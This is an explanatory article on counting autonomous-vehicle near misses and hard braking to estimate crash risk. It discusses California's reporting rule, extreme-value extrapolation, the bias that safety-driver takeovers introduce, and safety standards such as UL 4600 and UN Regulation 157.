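A company that logs every obstacle, including those its cars passed without a takeover, can calculate the share that its software recognized late. If the software recognized 6 of 20,000 obstacles late, the rate is 3 in 10,000. That rate depends far less on the safety driver's caution than a takeover count does, because the software would usually recognize a given obstacle at about the same distance whoever was supervising the car. The log would also help find the unnoticed dangers that Zhao and colleagues wanted to add to disengagement data.

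The company can count these events only if it keeps the data. The California DMV requires companies in commercial service to preserve the 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision for three years, but the rule doesn't cover near misses or gentle takeovers.

### California's hard-braking rule

Companies testing in California must now report some hard braking. The final wording of the rule, in the California DMV's adopted text, covers braking by the automated driving system that meets all of these conditions:

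- The car's speed falls by at least 3 meters per second, or about 7 mph.
- The deceleration exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second.
- The car is in autonomous mode on a public road with a posted speed limit of 35 mph or higher.

Braking at exactly 5 m/s² for half a second lowers the speed by only 2.5 m/s, so braking that barely meets the second condition has to last slightly longer to reach the 3 m/s required by the first. It is unclear from the text whether gentler braking just before or after counts toward the 3 m/s.

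The table applies the rule to the car approaching the ladder at 31 mph, and to a false alarm.

| Event | 35 mph road | 30 mph road |
|---|---|---|
| Software recognizes the ladder at 25 m and brakes at 5.3 m/s² | Reported | Not reported |
| Software recognizes the ladder at 27 m and brakes at 4.8 m/s² | Not reported | Not reported |
| Safety driver brakes gently at 45 m | Not reported | Not reported |
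| Safety driver brakes hard at 25 m | Not reported | Not reported |
| Software brakes at 6 m/s² for one second with nothing in the way | Reported | Not reported |

The safety driver's hard braking doesn't count because the rule covers only braking by the automated system. It may still appear in another report if the company decides that the driver was responding to a system failure. An event therefore adds to the hard-braking count only if the driver waits for the car to brake.

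The California DMV narrowed the rule after companies commented on earlier drafts. In its final statement, the department said it wanted to avoid too many reports of "benign safety maneuvers", which could mislead the public. It chose faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. That is a good reason if the main worry is that another car will rear-end the self-driving car, but not if the worry is that the self-driving car will recognize a pedestrian too late.

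San Francisco's transport agency made this objection before the state adopted the rule. In its comments, SFMTA (2025) supported reporting hard braking as an early sign of crash risk, but pointed out that almost no streets in the city other than freeways have speed limits of 35 mph or more. The reports would therefore probably include no braking on the city streets where much of California's automated driving had happened. The agency cited a risk of death of up to 25% for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, hit at less than 35 mph, and noted that IIHS tests cars' pedestrian braking at 12 and 25 mph. It asked the department to include any braking for a possible conflict with a vulnerable road user, whatever the speed limit, but the final rule does not include this.

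SFMTA also warned that a hard-braking event can be a sign of excellent driving or of unduly risky driving. The ladder behind the van and the ladder on the open road produce the same braking. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) has fields for the type of object, its distance and closing speed when it triggered the braking, the drop in speed and the strongest braking. An analyst can use the distance and closing speed to estimate the margin left. But the form has no field for when the object could first be seen, so an analyst can't use it to distinguish the two ladder cases or tell whether the software was slow.

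Companies can enter "no recognized object" as the trigger on the form, which could help the state find cars that brake when nothing is in the way. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that one test driver hurt by sudden, unexplained braking in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days. An analyst should count these false alarms separately from late recognition, since fixing one can make the other worse.

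Turning the reports into a rate will also be hard, because companies report each car's total miles but don't separate them by speed limit. A fleet that drove 100,000 miles might have 20 hard-braking events on faster roads. Its rate on those roads would be 2 per 1,000 miles if it drove 10,000 miles there, and 0.25 per 1,000 miles if it drove 80,000.

The California DMV requires companies in commercial service to report collisions, stranded cars and mileage, but does not appear to require routine reports of hard braking. Companies applying for commercial service must submit braking events from their testing. An earlier draft would also have required them to explain what led to each event and how they had fixed it, but the department dropped this requirement to reduce the burden of manual review.

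### Predicting collisions from near misses

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating the chance of events more extreme than any yet observed. Engineers can use it to estimate how often near misses would become collisions. They fit a curve to the worst near misses and extend it to a time to collision of zero, the point of contact.

*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) describes two ways of choosing the events. The block method divides the driving into blocks and takes the worst moment from each. The threshold method takes every event beyond a cutoff. This uses more of the data, but the results depend heavily on the cutoff, and the analyst has to avoid counting several moments of the same encounter as separate events.

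Here is an invented example of the threshold method. A car has 200 events per million miles in which the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. For each one, the analyst records how far below 1.5 it fell, and fits a curve with two parameters. The scale describes how far below the threshold events typically fall. The shape describes how quickly the more extreme events die out. The predicted number of collisions is

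collisions = events × (1 + shape × 1.5 / scale)^(−1/shape)

The 1.5 is the number of seconds between the threshold and contact. With a scale of 0.4 and a shape of −0.2, the part in brackets is 0.25. Raising it to the fifth power gives a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that an event ends in contact, so at 200 events per million miles we would expect about 0.2 collisions per million miles.

| Fitted shape | Predicted collisions per million miles |
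|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 4.7 |

The prediction is very sensitive to the shape parameter. It is nine times as high at −0.1 as at −0.2. At −0.3, the curve ends before it reaches contact, so the model gives collisions a probability of zero, which isn't credible.

Two hundred events are too few to estimate the shape precisely. If the best estimate is −0.2, its standard error is about 0.8 divided by the square root of 200, or 0.06, and the 95% range runs from about −0.31 to −0.09. Even with the scale held fixed, the predictions across that range run from zero to about two collisions per million miles. Halving the standard error would take four times as many events.

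### When a safety driver is on board

When a safety driver is on board, the record contains only the near misses that the driver's takeovers did not prevent. Extrapolating from these to collisions therefore estimates the collision rate with a safety driver, not the risk without one.

Takeovers can distort the estimate severely because they remove some of the worst events. In the example, about 11 of the 200 events have a time to collision below half a second if the shape is −0.1, and about 6 do if it is −0.2. If the safety drivers' early braking turned five of the 11 into gentle stops, an analyst could easily conclude that the car would have 0.2 collisions per million miles instead of 1.8.

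To correct for this, the company could replay each takeover in a simulator, estimate how close the car would have come to a collision without it, and add the estimate to the record before fitting the curve. Any errors in the simulator would then affect the prediction, and they would matter most for the few events closest to a collision.

### How far researchers have tested the predictions

Anis and colleagues applied the block method to trajectories that self-driving test cars recorded at 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They included near misses with curbs and medians as well as other vehicles. They modeled each vehicle as a rectangle because a point or circle often misrepresents turns and angled approaches.

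They tested the predictions with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For encounters between vehicles, the model scored 0.89 between intersections and 0.82 at them. For encounters with curbs and medians, it scored 0.79 and 0.75. These are good scores, but the model defines crash risk as the chance that time to collision falls below a critical threshold. It can therefore tell more dangerous encounters from less dangerous ones, but the scores don't establish that it predicts the right number of crashes.

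Laughter tested a different measure, which estimates what would happen if the vehicle ahead suddenly braked. In a simulation that held the gap and the braking fixed, there were more collisions when the car behind had been speeding up into the gap. This supports the idea behind the measure, but the simulated drivers followed simple rules and the braking was scripted.

A stricter test would compare predicted collisions with real ones over the same kind of driving, which Waymo could do with its driverless cars. Suppose it fitted the curve to near misses from one period and then drove another 20 million miles with the same software. In the example, a shape of −0.2 would predict 4 collisions and a shape of −0.1 would predict 36, a difference too large for chance to obscure. A company that still uses safety drivers can run a weaker version of the test by predicting its supervised collision rate.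 An accurate prediction would show that the curve describes near misses well, but it would not test the effect of the takeovers.

In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods that could reduce the test driving needed to show that a system is safe. They found that every method had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. This conclusion is more credible because the study was funded by a unit of a major car supplier, which would have benefited from less test driving.

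### Ways of counting

The simplest count is the raw total of events below a threshold. Severity classes add more detail. For example, Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, sorts simulated encounters by their lowest time to collision:

| Lowest time to collision | Class |
|---|---|
| 0 | Crash |
| Up to 0.5 seconds | Near-crash |
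| 0.5 to 1 second | High risk |
| 1 to 2 seconds | Risk |
| More than 2 seconds | Risk-free |

Under these classes, the car that recognizes the ladder at 25 meters has a high-risk event if it brakes at 6 m/s² and a risk event if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the safety driver brakes gently at 45 meters, the event counts as risk-free, no matter how late the software would have been. Zhou designed the classes for simulations without a safety driver, where this problem doesn't arise.

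Totals, severity classes and predicted collisions can lead to different conclusions about the same software. Suppose a company compares two versions over a million miles each, using the curves from the earlier example.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Events below 1.5 seconds | 200 | 300 |
| Events below 0.5 seconds | 11 | 9 |
| Fitted shape | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Predicted collisions | 1.8 | 0.3 |

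Version B looks 50% worse by the raw total, slightly better by the number of severe events, and six times better by predicted collisions. Predicted collisions are closest to what the company wants to know, but are also the least certain. The difference between 11 and 9 severe events could easily be due to chance, and the predictions depend heavily on such small differences. The company should publish all three figures, with a range for the prediction, and review each severe event.

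Under UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, a company makes a structured argument, containing many specific claims, that its product is safe enough. The standard uses safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold that tests one of those claims. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has reason to doubt the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

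The company might claim that its software recognizes at least 99.9% of pedestrians in time for ordinary braking. Over 20,000 encounters, it should find no more than about 20 late recognitions. If it finds 60, the claim is almost certainly false, and engineers know which part of the argument has failed without having to estimate how many collisions the 60 would cause. But an indicator tests only the claim it was designed to test. A car could meet every target for recognizing pedestrians and still turn left into gaps that are too small.

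Betschinske and colleagues use an example from ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that can arise without any malfunction, to show how a company can choose a threshold. An automatic emergency brake might react to an obstacle that isn't there, and the car behind might then hit the braking car. In the example, false braking must not happen more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. This threshold is cautious, because most false braking doesn't end in a collision.

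Suppose human drivers have one rear-end collision every 500,000 miles. The company would need 1.5 million miles without false braking to show with 95% confidence that the system meets this standard, by the formula for event-free driving in the previous section. Testing for a dangerous behavior takes far less driving than testing for deaths, as long as the company can justify the link between the behavior and deaths.

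### What the UN's rules ask for

UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on highways while the driver does something else. It treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² from the system as an emergency maneuver, and the car's data recorder must store each one's start and end times. The cutoff is almost the same as California's, but without the speed limit.

The manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones, such as collisions, to the authority that approved the vehicle. The regulation doesn't appear to require it to routinely report how often its cars brake hard. If a car recognized an obstacle late and stopped just in time, its recorder would contain a timestamp, but regulators might not learn of the event unless the manufacturer considered it critical.

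### Objections to counting near misses

Any threshold is partly arbitrary. Under California's rule, the car in the example has a reportable event if it recognizes the ladder at 26 meters and has to brake at 5.1 m/s², but not if it recognizes the ladder at 27 meters and has to brake at 4.8 m/s², although the two events are almost equally dangerous. A company can reduce the problem by publishing counts at several thresholds, or the full distribution of margins. Readers can then see whether the choice of threshold affects a comparison. It hardly matters if version B has fewer events than version A at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds, but it does matter if the order changes, as it does in the example.

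Companies can also design their cars to stay below the threshold. A car that never brakes harder than 4.9 m/s² would have no hard-braking events to report in California, but it would hit the ladder at about 9 mph if it recognized it at 25 meters. Such a crude limit would show up in the collision report if collisions were common enough. A subtler change might not show up for a long time, because many obstacles move out of the way and many apparent obstacles aren't there. The margin at recognition is harder to manipulate by changing how the car brakes, since it is measured before braking starts. The company still decides what counts as correct recognition, so an auditor would need to compare a sample of its logs with the recordings.

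Roadside sensors could provide a check that doesn't depend on the company. Salah and colleagues describe lidar units that can track vehicles and pedestrians up to about 100 meters away in all directions, without recording faces or license plates. A city could use them to compare the near misses of self-driving cars and human drivers at the same intersection. The sensors work less well in heavy rain, fog and snow. They also can't show when a car's software recognized a pedestrian, or distinguish a gentle takeover from ordinary careful driving.

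A more basic objection is that near misses may not resemble the crashes that hurt people. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. Data on how late Waymo's software recognizes obstacles ahead would not have predicted these crashes.

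This is a good reason to count each kind of conflict separately, including those with traffic behind the car. Anis and colleagues found that different factors predict near misses with vehicles and near misses with curbs, so a single curve for all near misses would be misleading. Late recognition still matters, even though some crashes involve another vehicle hitting a stationary Waymo from behind. A company might have few collisions with pedestrians because its software recognizes them in time or because it has been lucky so far, and the margins can help distinguish the two.

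A self-driving car can create danger without driving close to anything. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that drove onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake in October 2025 and stopped in the right lane. Four vehicles got around it safely over the next two minutes. Then an SUV tried to pass it and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Because the Waymo was stationary, neither its braking nor its distance from obstacles ahead would have given warning. An indicator for stops in live traffic lanes would have recorded the danger before the SUV arrived.
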